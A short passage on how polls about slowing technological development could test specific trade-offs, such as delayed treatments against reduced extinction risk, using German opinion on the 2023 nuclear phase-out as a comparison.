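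Pollsters could test this by asking about a specific trade-off, such as a five-year delay in new treatments in return for cutting the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 per cent. Without such questions, the polls are better evidence that people would accept a short slowdown than that they would accept a long one. Most Germans, for example, supported giving up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but when the last reactors closed in April 2023, after a year of high energy prices, 59 per cent told a poll for the broadcaster ARD that closing them was wrong.
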